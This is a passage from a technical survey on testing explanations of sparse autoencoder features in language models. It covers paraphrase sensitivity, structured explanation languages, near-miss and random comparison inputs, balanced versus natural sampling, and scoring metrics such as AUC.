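*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) examines one reason why features miss texts they should respond to. It studies TopK SAEs, which give every feature a score, keep the k highest scores and set the rest, and any negative scores, to zero. A feature can therefore become inactive because other features outscore it, even if its own score has hardly changed.

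They started from texts on which a feature was active and had GPT-4o paraphrase them, then checked by hand that the meaning was the same. Their sensitivity for feature i is

Sᵢ = E over x with Aᵢ(x) = 1 of P(Aᵢ(x′) = 1)

where x is an original text, x′ is a random paraphrase of it, and Aᵢ is 1 when the feature is active. In other words, it is the average chance that an active feature survives a paraphrase.

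The main experiments used GPT-2 small. Average sensitivity for rare features, which the paper defines as those active on 0.5% to 5% of the model's activations, fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128. Sensitivity hardly changed with the number of features in the SAE. The cutoff for counting a feature as active explains much of the loss. Among active features with scores closest to the cutoff, 94% became inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. A feature near the cutoff could therefore fail a generation test even if its explanation is accurate and the generated texts are well written.

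Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, and was higher when more features were active at once. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Tian and colleagues' SAEs had a separate threshold for each feature instead of a shared limit of k. Their new texts usually keep the activating word, whereas a paraphrase may replace it. Huang and colleagues average GPT-2's activations over all the tokens before measuring the features. Neither pattern necessarily holds for SAEs in general.

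The word "rare" is also misleading, because about 8,800 of the 11,900 features that were ever active in the largest GPT-2 SAE fell below the 0.5% limit. The averages exclude these features.

Huang and colleagues then changed the training so that a feature active on the original text would stay ahead of its closest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of the rare features from 0.467 to 0.555. The change had almost no effect on an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. In a further check on GPT-2, the share of rare features that stayed active on a correct paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, from 45.2% to 50.7%. Most of the gain may therefore come from features being active more often on any text, and a contrastive score would show little improvement.

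### Replacing prose with a structured language

When the explanation is the problem, a more precise language might help. Boggust and colleagues replace prose with semantic regexes, which resemble the patterns programmers use to search text. For example, `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color", `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring", and `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue". A pattern can also specify a sequence or a context. For instance, `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches the colour in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies".

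One study compared semantic regexes with two kinds of prose description on 100 features per layer in three sets of SAEs. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the descriptions and then generated texts from them. The scores are for clarity, which is FADE's generation test. A score of 1 means that every generated text activates the feature more strongly than every random text, and 0 means chance.

| SAE features | Prose, OpenAI's method | Prose, Paulo and colleagues' method | Semantic regexes |
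|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 25,000 per layer | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 per layer | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 per layer | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Semantic regexes did about as well as the better prose method, so the structured language did not improve the generated inputs. The prompt for writing regexes was adapted from that method's prompt, so this is a reasonably direct comparison of the two languages. The two prose methods differed by at least 0.20, far more than the regexes differed from the better one, so how the model arrives at a description seems to matter more than the language it uses. On detection, a prediction test, the better prose method scored 0.05 to 0.07 higher than the regexes.

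The helper model may not have used the new language well. It had to learn the notation from a short description, and one example in the prompt for generating texts uses a "topic" element that the language does not have. The results were similar with the larger GPT-4o, though, so using a more capable model did not remove the limitation.

People did somewhat better with semantic regexes, the structured form. The user study involved 24 AI experts and 12 features with accurate descriptions in both forms. For each description, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and a fourth that almost fitted the description but should not activate it. The score was the feature's highest activation on the first three phrases minus its activation on the fourth. For 9 of the 12 features, the average score was at least as high with semantic regexes as with the other form.

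For a feature that responds to times followed by "p.m.", everyone who saw the regex included "p.m." in their phrases, but one person who read the prose description took it to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out. For days of the week, the prose description worked better. The regex was accurate but didn't show that the feature needed a full sentence, while the prose description mentioned specific events, which led people to write longer phrases that produced stronger responses.

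## Choosing inputs that do not fit the explanation

Some components respond to almost any fluent sentence. Suppose a researcher tests one of them against the explanation "expressions of disbelief", and all ten of the helper model's sentences activate it. Counting successes, as EleutherAI did in its generation test, would therefore give the explanation a perfect score. But ten sentences about gardening would have activated the component too. If its average response is 3.1 to the disbelief sentences and 3.0 to the gardening ones, the difference of 0.1 shows that disbelief has almost no effect on the response.

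The comparison is fair only if the unrelated inputs differ from the related ones in the concept and in little else. The helper model can write text that avoids the concept, a program can draw text at random from a corpus, or the researcher can look for near misses, which almost fit the explanation or closely resemble inputs that activate the component.

### Text written to avoid the concept

SASC prompts its helper model for phrases that are "not similar to" the candidate explanation. The same model writes the related and unrelated phrases from nearly the same prompt, so the two sets tend to match in length, grammar and tone. A component that responds to short, tidy phrases responds equally to both sets, and subtracting one response from the other cancels that effect.

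The instruction to avoid a concept is the weak point. A model asked to avoid disbelief might write "I never doubted her for a moment", which uses the word "doubted". It might take "not similar" to mean "opposite" and produce ten expressions of trust, or write about the weather ten times. Some concepts, such as nouns, are so common that a model can hardly write a normal sentence without them.

An accidental mention of the concept raises the average response to the unrelated set, so a sound explanation scores too low. Odd text can make even a poor explanation score well, because a component may respond weakly to anything unnatural. Singh and colleagues warn of this kind of bias in SASC. In July 2024, EleutherAI considered asking a model for counterexamples but did not try it, based on an unmeasured impression that models of the time "aren't great at consistently generating negations" or text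 that almost contains a concept.

Researchers can reuse sentences that the helper model wrote for other explanations, which avoids having to tell it what to leave out. These sentences already have the right style and length. Singh and colleagues did something similar when they ran the strings for each explanation through all their artificial components. Researchers still have to check for overlap, since a sentence written for "sarcasm" may well express disbelief.

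### Text drawn at random from a corpus

Other tests, including FADE's clarity score, compare the related inputs with random excerpts of ordinary text. These excerpts do not depend on how the helper model represents the concept, and they cover many more subjects than ten written sentences can. They also take little compute, because the researcher can record a component's responses to them once and reuse the results for every candidate explanation.

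However, corpus text differs from generated text in many ways besides the concept. Web pages contain menus, code, half-sentences and typing errors, while a helper model usually writes complete, correct sentences. A component that responds to well-formed prose will therefore respond more strongly to generated sentences on any subject, and every explanation of it will score well, which the comparison set was meant to prevent.

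Length causes a similar problem. Suppose any token has a 1% chance of producing a high response, whatever the text is about. A 15-token sentence then has a 14% chance of containing at least one, and a 64-token excerpt has a 47% chance. If the researcher takes the maximum over tokens, long excerpts will look more active than short generated sentences, and good explanations will score lower. Averaging over tokens has the opposite bias, making long excerpts look less active than short sentences.

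Random text may contain the concept that the explanation describes. If 30% of random sentences are in the past tense, a perfect past-tense detector that returns 1 or 0 will average 1.0 on the related inputs and 0.3 on the unrelated ones. Its correct explanation scores 0.7, the difference between the two averages, while an equally correct explanation of a rare concept scores nearly 1. Filtering the random sample fixes this, but the researcher needs a judge to decide which sentences fit the explanation.

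One measurement suggests how large an accidental difference between two sets can be. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) built a direction for each of 500 concepts. They averaged a model's activations over 48 texts that contained the concept and subtracted the average over 48 texts that did not. A contrastive score uses the same subtraction, but they applied it to a whole layer of activations at once. All concepts in a genre, such as code, shared the same concept-free texts.

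The median cosine similarity between directions for two concepts in the same genre was 0.73, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, even though different concepts should have different directions. Much of the difference between each concept's texts and the shared comparison texts therefore came from something that the genre's concept texts had in common. A component that detected this common feature could score well for nearly any explanation in the genre.

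### What near misses add

Even when the two sets match in style, most unrelated inputs are too easy. The pets example from Oikarinen and colleagues, adapted slightly into a generation test, shows why. The neuron returns 1 for pictures of dogs and cats and 0 for everything else, and "pets" here means only dogs and cats. An image model generates ten pictures that fit each explanation. Half of its pictures for "animals" show dogs or cats, and the other half show bears, monkeys and flamingos. The score is the average response to the related pictures minus the average response to the unrelated ones.

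| Explanation | Average on related pictures | Score with random pictures of objects | Near misses | Score with near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 cats, 5 wolves | 0.5 |
| pets | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 wolves, 5 foxes | 1.0 |
| animals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 plants | 0.5 |

When the unrelated pictures are random, "animals" scores lower because half of its related pictures fail to activate the neuron. But "dogs" gets the same perfect score as "pets", because neither set of pictures shows that the neuron also responds to cats. Adding cats to the unrelated pictures for "dogs" lowers its score to 0.5, because they activate the neuron strongly.

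Oikarinen and colleagues use precision and recall to describe the two errors. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the explanation. On their six original pictures, "dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, while "animal" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Related inputs measure only precision, so they cannot separate "dogs" from "pets".

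The rule holds for any component. Call the set of inputs that fit the explanation E and the set that activates the component A. Related inputs come from E, so they can expose an explanation that is too broad, by landing on inputs in E but not in A. Unrelated inputs come from outside E. They can expose an explanation that is too narrow, but only if some of them land in A. For a random input from outside E, the chance of this is

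P(in A and not in E) / P(not in E)

Most SAE features are active on only a tiny fraction of excerpts. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of excerpts, and the explanation is so wrong that it covers none of them. There would still be only about a 5% chance that fifty random excerpts include one that activates the feature.

A near miss is therefore useful when it does not fit the explanation but a rival explanation predicts a strong response to it. Cats are a good test of "dogs" because they fit the rival "pets". For the disbelief neuron, "What a lovely surprise" tests the rival "surprise". The researcher has to think of the right rival, though. If all ten near misses for "dogs" had been wolves, which are not pets, the explanation's score would have stayed at 1.0.

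De Schamphelaere and colleagues studied a case where the correct trigger is known. They trained small add-ons to a model's weights, each of which made the model produce certain words after a particular three-digit code. The training included near-miss codes to teach the add-ons to ignore them. On new prompts, the add-ons responded to 95.3% of those with the right code, 4.5% of those with near-miss codes, and 0.1% of those with other codes. An explanation such as "responds to 864" would look almost exact if tested only on ordinary wrong codes, but near misses reveal errors 45 times as often.

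Near misses also make scores harder to compare. In the table, "dogs" is tested against cats and wolves, while "animals" is tested only against plants, so a low score could mean either a bad explanation or a hard set of inputs. One solution is to test rival explanations on a shared pool. Suppose the pool has five pictures each of dogs, cats, wolves and plants, and all 20 are sorted by whether they fit each explanation. "Pets" scores 1.0. "Dogs" scores 0.67 because a third of the pictures outside it activate the neuron, and "animals" scores 0.67 because a third of the pictures inside it do not.

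### Counterexamples to "reasoning" features

Researchers often find features for a behaviour by comparing text that shows the behaviour with text that does not. If the two kinds of text also differ in style, the features they find may detect the style. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used near misses to check for this in the study of reasoning features whose keyword results appear above. Their preprint, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, sets out three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature. It should respond much more strongly to reasoning than to other text, not respond to other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, and keep responding when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

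The first step applies the usual contrastive method. For each feature, they took the maximum response in every passage and computed Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages in units of the pooled standard deviation:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / s_pooled

The 100 features with the highest d in each combination of model, layer and dataset were kept. All of them would score well with "reasoning" as the explanation and ordinary text as the unrelated set. But step-by-step solutions contain more words such as "wait", "but" and "let" than direct answers do, so d cannot distinguish features that detect reasoning from features that detect these words.

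The second step, the token insertion described earlier, turns the ordinary passages into near misses. The researchers put three tokens at the start of a passage, scattered them through it, or used them to replace random words. In other versions they inserted two- or three-token sequences, or added the words that usually come before an activating token. They then computed d again, this time between the altered and unaltered passages. Each altered passage has the same subject and nearly the same wording as its original, so the inserted tokens are the obvious cause of any change.

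Features with a statistically significant effect counted as token-driven if d was at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven from 0.2 to 0.5. All other features counted as context-dependent. A feature with a d of 0.2 responds only slightly more to the altered text, so this result does not show that it is a plain word detector.

In the third step, a language model guessed what pattern each context-dependent feature might detect and wrote text with that pattern but no reasoning, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins with "Okay". The model also paraphrased the reasoning passages that activated the feature most, keeping the meaning but trying to suppress the activation. The texts without reasoning serve as near misses, and the paraphrases as difficult related inputs.

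None of the features that Ma and colleagues analysed met all three requirements. The language model reliably found counterexamples of both kinds, which suggests that EleutherAI's doubts about asking a model for them no longer hold, at least when the model has a specific pattern to aim for. But the count of zero partly reflects the method. An active search can probably find counterexamples to most explanations, including good ones, because few features match any description perfectly. To interpret the zero, a researcher would need to know how often the same search finds counterexamples to an explanation that nobody disputes, such as one that names a single word. The plain-language summary of the published version makes the safer claim that shallow cues can explain most of the candidate features.

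The preprint also gives a theoretical reason to expect features that follow cues. It treats the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and g is a random vector spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, one for each way in which the wording or structure can vary. Suppose an SAE has a feature for every direction and chooses its feature values z to minimise ‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the columns of W are the directions. The λ penalty takes a fixed amount, λ/2, off every value and sets small ones to zero. A single large cue survives this, but a signal divided among many small values does not. The expected squared size of what remains of the varying part is at most

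b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2. The cue keeps 0.9 of its size however many other directions there are. With 100 other directions, u is 1 and at most 48% of the varying part's squared size survives. With 900, u is 3 and the limit is 0.3%. The model is deliberately idealised. Real SAEs have to learn their directions, and reasoning may not spread out so evenly. Still, the model suggests that the confusion between a behaviour and its usual vocabulary is systematic, and that any test of an explanation that names a behaviour should include near misses containing that vocabulary.

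### Near misses in prediction tests

Near misses reveal overly broad explanations in a prediction test, but overly narrow ones in a generation test. In a prediction test, the researcher sorts the inputs by the component's response rather than by the explanation, so the negative examples are inputs on which the component was inactive. For the pets neuron, these include wolves and bears. A judge given the explanation "animals" will wrongly predict a response to both, which shows that the explanation is too broad. A judge given "dogs" will correctly predict no response to either, and will make its mistakes on the cats, which are among the active examples.

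In 2024, EleutherAI saw the need for negatives that are harder to distinguish from activating text. Random excerpts that do not activate the feature are an even weaker test in larger SAEs, where one general feature often splits into several specific ones. An explanation that fits all of these specific features will pass on random text even though it cannot tell them apart. EleutherAI therefore looked for features with similar decoder directions, which an SAE uses to rebuild the model's activations, and drew negatives from the text that activates those features. It put the results in an appendix because two similar features can be active on the same text, and the method did not fully account for this. It also proposed searching for sentences with similar embeddings and replacing activating tokens with synonyms that do not activate the feature.

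Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also choose negative sentences by similarity. They argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and fail to account for features with several meanings. They report that similar negatives are better at proving explanations wrong and expose biases in existing methods. They combine these negatives with a new format that breaks an explanation into components and a tree search that refines it step by step.

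Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the same features with both kinds of negative. They trained SAEs on eight language models and sampled 100 features at random from each. One language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, and another, the judge, used the description to estimate whether the feature was active at the end of a short excerpt. Each feature had up to 50 active excerpts, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 inactive ones on which a feature with a similar decoder direction was active. The score is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen active excerpt as more likely to be active than a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

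| Model | Qwen explains, random negatives | Qwen explains, near misses | Mistral explains, random negatives | Mistral explains, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
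| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

The average score falls from 0.79 on random negatives to 0.68 on near misses when Qwen writes the descriptions, and from 0.76 to 0.68 when Mistral does. Guessing would score 0.5, so the first fall removes about 40% of the judge's advantage over chance. Differences between models also shrink. With Qwen's descriptions, features from Gemma-2-9B seem much easier to explain than those from GPT-2 on random negatives, but the two are level on near misses.

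Near misses also weaken one of the study's comparisons. Delisle and Tan mainly study a few extremely large activations that let a single direction dominate an SAE's training, and their remedy is to remove that direction before training. They report in their main text that this made the 100 most important features easier to explain in GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B. They measured this with random negatives. With Mistral's descriptions, the average gain over the five models is 0.08 on random negatives but only 0.02 on near misses, and in two of the models it disappears. With Qwen's descriptions, the average gain falls from 0.20 to 0.14, so the improvement does not depend entirely on using random negatives.

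Poor explanations account for only part of the fall. These are TopK SAEs with k = 64, so a feature can be inactive because a similar one scored higher. The excerpt may still fit the explanation, in which case a judge that answers "active" is right about the concept, but the test counts an error. The researchers chose excerpts on which a similar feature was active, so they may have collected many such cases.

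A different definition of closeness seems to give much easier near misses. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested descriptions of 512 features. For each feature, they used 20 active excerpts, ten with no activation, and ten near misses, on which the feature's signal stayed below the threshold for counting as active. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the descriptions and acted as the judge. It rejected 91% of the negatives when using descriptions based on corpus excerpts. Even if all its mistakes on negatives were near misses, it rejected about 82% of the near misses.

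Most of the lost accuracy was on the active excerpts, of which the judge recognised 71%. With descriptions based on text from a model trained to activate each feature, the judge rejected more of the negatives (99%) but recognised only 38% of the active excerpts. These descriptions were too narrow, which no inactive excerpt can show, however close it is. With a description borrowed from a different feature, the judge rejected 94% of the negatives, slightly more than with the feature's own corpus-based description.

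These near misses produce responses just below the threshold, but their meaning need not be close to what the feature represents. The threshold was about 1.6, while the strongest corpus responses of two features that the paper shows in detail were about 16 and 27. A response just below the threshold is therefore very weak, and EleutherAI found that weakly activating text tends to be less related to what a feature represents. An excerpt that activates a neighbouring feature is more likely to share the original feature's subject, and so to fit an explanation that is slightly too broad.

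## Why the two sets are often the same size

SASC uses ten related and ten unrelated strings for each explanation, and *SAEExplainer* uses five texts of each kind. Both tests are balanced in that their two sets are the same size, which reduces random error in the score. A test can also be balanced by matching the sets in length, style and topic, so that only the explained property differs between them. This matching removes systematic error, and a test can have either kind of balance without the other.

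### Equal numbers and random error

Suppose the score is the difference between two average responses, and the researcher can afford 20 inputs in total. A fresh batch of inputs would give slightly different averages, so the score has a variance. If responses within each set have variance s², the average over n₁ related inputs has variance s²/n₁, and the average over n₂ unrelated inputs has variance s²/n₂. When the inputs are independent, the two variances add up, even though the score subtracts one average from the other:

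variance of the score = s²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For a fixed total, this is smallest when n₁ and n₂ are equal.

| Related and unrelated inputs | Variance of the score | Standard error | Balanced test with the same variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.20s² | 0.45s | 20 inputs |
| 5 and 15 | 0.27s² | 0.52s | 15 inputs |
| 2 and 18 | 0.56s² | 0.75s | about 7 inputs |

A moderately uneven split therefore wastes a quarter of the inputs, and a very uneven one wastes most of them.

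The two sets often have different spreads, though. An SAE feature returns 0 on most unrelated texts, while its responses to related texts may range from 0 to 60. The best split is proportional to the standard deviations (n₁/n₂ = s₁/s₂). If s₁ is three times s₂, 15 related and 5 unrelated inputs give a variance of 9/15 + 1/5 = 0.8, in units of s₂², compared with 1.0 for ten of each. But a researcher who wrongly expects the unrelated set to have the larger spread, and uses 5 related and 15 unrelated inputs, gets 1.87. Equal numbers are a safe default because they never give more than twice the smallest possible variance, however different the spreads are.

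Making the two sets the same size does not make up for their being small. Van der Ben and colleagues redrew the active examples in their prediction tests and also compared the ten highest-scoring features from each draw. For simulation, detection and a third score, purity, the two lists overlapped about as much as they would by chance, or less.

### Matching and systematic error

Adding inputs does not help if the sets differ in something besides the concept. Suppose the proposed explanation is that a component responds to disbelief, but it actually responds to dialogue, averaging 3 on spoken lines and 1 on other prose. The helper model writes its sentences of disbelief as spoken lines and its unrelated sentences as encyclopedia entries. The difference between the averages is then about 2 whether each set has ten sentences or a thousand, so the extra sentences only make the wrong conclusion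 look more certain. If half of each set were dialogue, both averages would be 2 and the difference would be 0.

The closest form of matching uses pairs of inputs, one related and one unrelated. For example, "I heard they cancelled the match" has the same speaker and topic as "I can't believe they cancelled the match", and almost the same length. The researcher subtracts one response from the other in each pair and averages the differences. Pairing makes the two sets the same size and can also reduce random error. With n pairs, the variance of the average difference is 2s²(1 − ρ)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the two responses in a pair. Ten pairs with a correlation of 0.5 give a variance of 0.10s², half that of two unpaired sets of ten inputs.

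Researchers cannot match the two sets on every property. If the explanation is "football", an unrelated text on the same topic would also be about football. Matching can also remove part of the concept. If the "anger" texts and the unrelated texts have the same number of insults and exclamation marks, there may be little anger left to detect.

### A fixed chance level

Equal numbers also help when the score is accuracy, the share of inputs that a judge or component classifies correctly. With 10 inputs of each kind, random guessing gets half right on average, and always answering "no" gets exactly half. With 2 related and 18 unrelated inputs, always answering "no" scores 90%.

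The prediction test in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses an uneven mix of related and unrelated excerpts. For each feature, a judge sees ten random excerpts, the two that activate the feature most strongly, and two sampled with a preference for stronger activation. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which uses this test, the judge may answer "None", and the score is its accuracy over the 14 excerpts. If none of the random excerpts activates the feature, a judge that always answers "None" scores 71%, so a score of 80% is only 9 percentage points above that baseline.

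*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes the same test with the mix reversed, using two top excerpts, ten sampled by strength and two random ones. Always answering "yes" would then score 86%. This may be a mistake in the description, since the paper also reports following the SAEBench defaults. If the description is correct, the paper's scores are not comparable with others from the benchmark.

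A high cutoff avoids most of the problem. Tian and colleagues used the SAEBench test to select interpretable features, requiring a score of at least 0.9. With 14 excerpts, this allows only one mistake, so the judge must have recognised at least three of the four excerpts chosen for their activity. Another remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on inactive inputs, because any constant answer then scores 50% regardless of the proportion of active inputs.

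### Rare concepts in ordinary text

Half the inputs in a balanced test are related, but most concepts are rare in ordinary data. Oikarinen and colleagues note, for example, that each class in the photo collection ImageNet covers about 0.1% of the images.

Suppose one text in 1,000 expresses disbelief, and a component is active on 90% of these texts and 5% of all others. In a balanced test with 100 texts of each kind, it is active on 90 related and 5 unrelated texts, so about 95% of its activations are on disbelief. In 100,000 ordinary texts, it is active on 90 of the 100 that express disbelief and 4,995 of the 99,900 that don't, so under 2% of its activations are on disbelief.

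A 5% rate on unrelated texts is plausible even for a feature that is rarely active. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates chosen features, classes features of Gemma 2 2B as low-density if they are active less than 0.1% of the time. If a feature were active on one token in 1,000, at random, it would be active at least once in about 5% of 50-token texts.

Both percentages are correct. The balanced figure describes how strongly the component favours disbelief. Someone who sees the component activate in ordinary use and wants to know why needs the natural figure. The component is 18 times as likely to be active on a related text as on an unrelated one, so an activation multiplies the odds that a text is related by 18. This raises the odds from 1:1 to 18:1 in the balanced test, but only from 1:999 to 18:999 in ordinary text.

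How a score combines the two sets determines whether it changes with the mix. The table gives several scores for this component, assuming it returns 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Precision here is the share of the component's activations that occur on related text. Oikarinen and colleagues call this share recall, as in the pets example, because they treat the explanation, not the component, as the predictor.

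| Score | Half the texts are related | One text in 1,000 is related |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average responses | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| F1, which combines precision with the share of related texts that activate the component | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Average precision, which averages precision over different cutoffs | 0.90 | 0.02 |
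| Correlation | 0.85 | 0.12 |

The AUC and the difference between the averages stay the same because they depend only on how the component responds within each set. Precision, average precision and F1 fall sharply because unrelated texts far outnumber related ones. Accuracy rises slightly, but treating every text as unrelated would now give an accuracy of 0.999.

The same caution applies to prediction tests. Paulo and colleagues include inactive excerpts in detection so that it measures both precision and recall, but that precision holds only for the test's mix of active and inactive excerpts.

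### Evidence from balanced and natural samples

In the test by Oikarinen and colleagues described earlier, explanations that were too broad often went undetected when the samples were half top-activating and half random. These samples are balanced on the component's response, not on the explanation, so the results apply directly to prediction tests but only indirectly to generation tests.

The half-and-half samples also did worse than ordinary random samples on components whose function was already known, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. The researchers measured how consistently correlation ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0. Correlation scored 0.88 with ordinary sampling, the best of all the measures tested, but only 0.66 with half-and-half sampling.

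In a simulation that makes the cause clearer, the researchers took a component that matched its explanation perfectly and again broadened the explanation to cover twice as many inputs. With a half-and-half sample, the correlation fell noticeably in 92.8% of runs when the component was active on 10% of inputs, in 22.6% when it was active on 1%, and in 2.7% when it was active on 0.1%.

The samples contained 25 top-activating and 25 random inputs. When 0.1% of inputs are active, the broader explanation wrongly covers about one extra input in 1,000, and 25 random inputs will include one of these about 2.5% of the time. A larger half-and-half sample would include more of them, but they would still be few compared with the active half, so the correlation would hardly change. In the full data, there are as many extra inputs as active ones, and the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71.

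The remedy is to choose inputs unevenly and then correct for the uneven selection. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, where crowdworkers labelled pictures. A small random sample often contains no picture of a rare concept, so the correlation can't be estimated. The researchers therefore favoured pictures that activated the neuron and that an image model scored as likely to show the concept. They then weighted each picture by its probability under random sampling divided by its probability of selection. This method needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for a similar error.

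The same correction recovers the natural figure in the disbelief example. A balanced sample of 100 and 100 includes related texts 500 times too often, so each gets a weight of 0.002, and each unrelated text gets a weight of 1.998. The 90 related activations then count as 0.18 and the 5 unrelated ones as 9.99, so 1.8% of the weighted activations are on related texts. This estimate depends heavily on the number of unrelated activations. If there had happened to be two instead of five, the estimate would have been 4.3%, and if there had been eight, it would have been 1.1%.

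Labelling errors also matter more when a concept is rare. The crowdworkers mislabelled about 13% of pictures. If one picture in 1,000 shows a concept, a single worker with that error rate would wrongly report it in about 130 of the others. Combining several workers' labels with Bayes' rule cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. A generation test largely avoids this problem for the related inputs, because the researcher knows which concept each text was meant to express.

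The weighting cannot be applied directly to generation tests because it requires the probability of each input in ordinary data, which nobody knows for a sentence that a helper model has just written. The researcher has to assume that real expressions of disbelief would activate the component as often as the generated ones do.

### When unequal sets are better

The case for equal numbers holds only if every input takes the same amount of compute. But a helper model has to write each related text, while responses to corpus text take little compute to collect and can be reused for every explanation. With ten related texts and a standard deviation of s in both sets, the variance is 0.20s² with ten unrelated texts, 0.11s² with 100 and just over 0.10s² with several thousand. The best number of texts in each set is inversely proportional to the square root of the compute per text, so if a related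 text takes 100 times as much compute as an unrelated one, the best ratio is ten unrelated texts for each related one.

Puri and colleagues take this approach in FADE's clarity score. The score compares every related text with every unrelated one, so a few examples of the concept among the unrelated texts barely change it. If one unrelated text in 1,000 expresses the concept, the AUC of an otherwise perfect component falls only from 1 to about 0.9995. Singh and colleagues also suggest using a large set of neutral corpus text instead of generated unrelated strings. *CoSy* (2024), a test for explanations of image neurons, uses a control set of existing images.

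A large unrelated set can also reveal errors that ten texts would miss. A component that is active on 5% of unrelated texts has a 60% chance of being inactive on all ten, so it will often look perfectly selective in a balanced test with 20 inputs. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,000 unrelated texts with no activations.

Some measures don't need unrelated inputs. Tian and colleagues' measure of sensitivity, for example, uses only related texts, ten for each feature. If the true rate is 90%, the standard error is 9 percentage points with ten texts, compared with 13 with five.

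A larger random set does little to expose explanations that are too narrow, so near misses are still needed. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated an explanation that covered only half of the inputs that activated an ideal component. The AUC fell by 0.17 when the component was active on about half of all inputs, but by only 0.0003 when it was active on one in 1,000. A larger random set would contain the missed inputs in the same tiny proportion, so it would not lower the AUC any further.

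## Turning the responses into a score

A generation test ends with two lists of numbers. Researchers have several ways of reducing them to one score, and these can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a feature gives the following responses to five related and five unrelated texts:

- related texts: 4, 3, 0, 5, 3
- unrelated texts: 0, 1, 0, 0, 4

The feature's responses have a standard deviation of 2 over a large corpus. The numbers are invented but include the usual complications. One related text does not activate the feature, one unrelated text activates it strongly, and several responses are exactly 0.

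### Scores that use the size of the responses

The related texts average 3 and the unrelated texts average 1, so the mean difference is 2. Dividing this by the corpus standard deviation, as in SASC, gives 1.0 in corpus units.

With so few texts, the result is imprecise. The sample variances are 3.5 for the related texts and 3.0 for the unrelated ones, so the standard error of the mean difference is √(3.5/5 + 3.0/5) = 1.14, or 0.57 in corpus units. Two standard errors on either side of 1.0 give a range from about −0.1 to 2.1, so the result is consistent with no effect.

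*CoSy* instead divides by the standard deviation of the unrelated responses, which here is √3.0 = 1.73, giving a score of 1.15. Its divisor is stable because it uses a whole validation set of images as its unrelated inputs, but a divisor computed from five texts is not. If the unrelated response of 4 had been 1, the score would have jumped from 1.15 to 4.75, while the score in corpus units would have risen only from 1.0 to 1.3. If all five unrelated responses had been 0, the divisor would be 0 and the score would be undefined. For a feature that is active on 5% of unrelated texts, this happens 77% of the time.

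### Scores that use only the order

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related text gets a stronger response than a randomly chosen unrelated one. Five texts of each kind make 25 pairs. The related text has the stronger response in 17 of them and the weaker response in 4, and the other 4 are ties. AUC is (17 + 2)/25 = 0.76 if a tie counts as half a win, and 17/25 = 0.68 if it counts as zero. An explanation unrelated to the component should get about 0.5 when ties count as half.

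The Gini coefficient rescales AUC so that chance is 0 and perfect separation is 1:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

When ties count as half, the Gini coefficient equals the share of pairs in which the related text produces the larger response minus the share in which it produces the smaller one. Here it is (17 − 4)/25 = 0.52, the same as 2 × 0.76 − 1. Puri and colleagues use its absolute value as their clarity score.

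Average precision gives more weight to the strongest responses. The researcher lowers a cutoff through the responses and, at each step, computes precision (the share of texts at or above the cutoff that are related) and recall (the share of related texts that are at or above the cutoff). The researcher then multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that step and adds the results to get the score.

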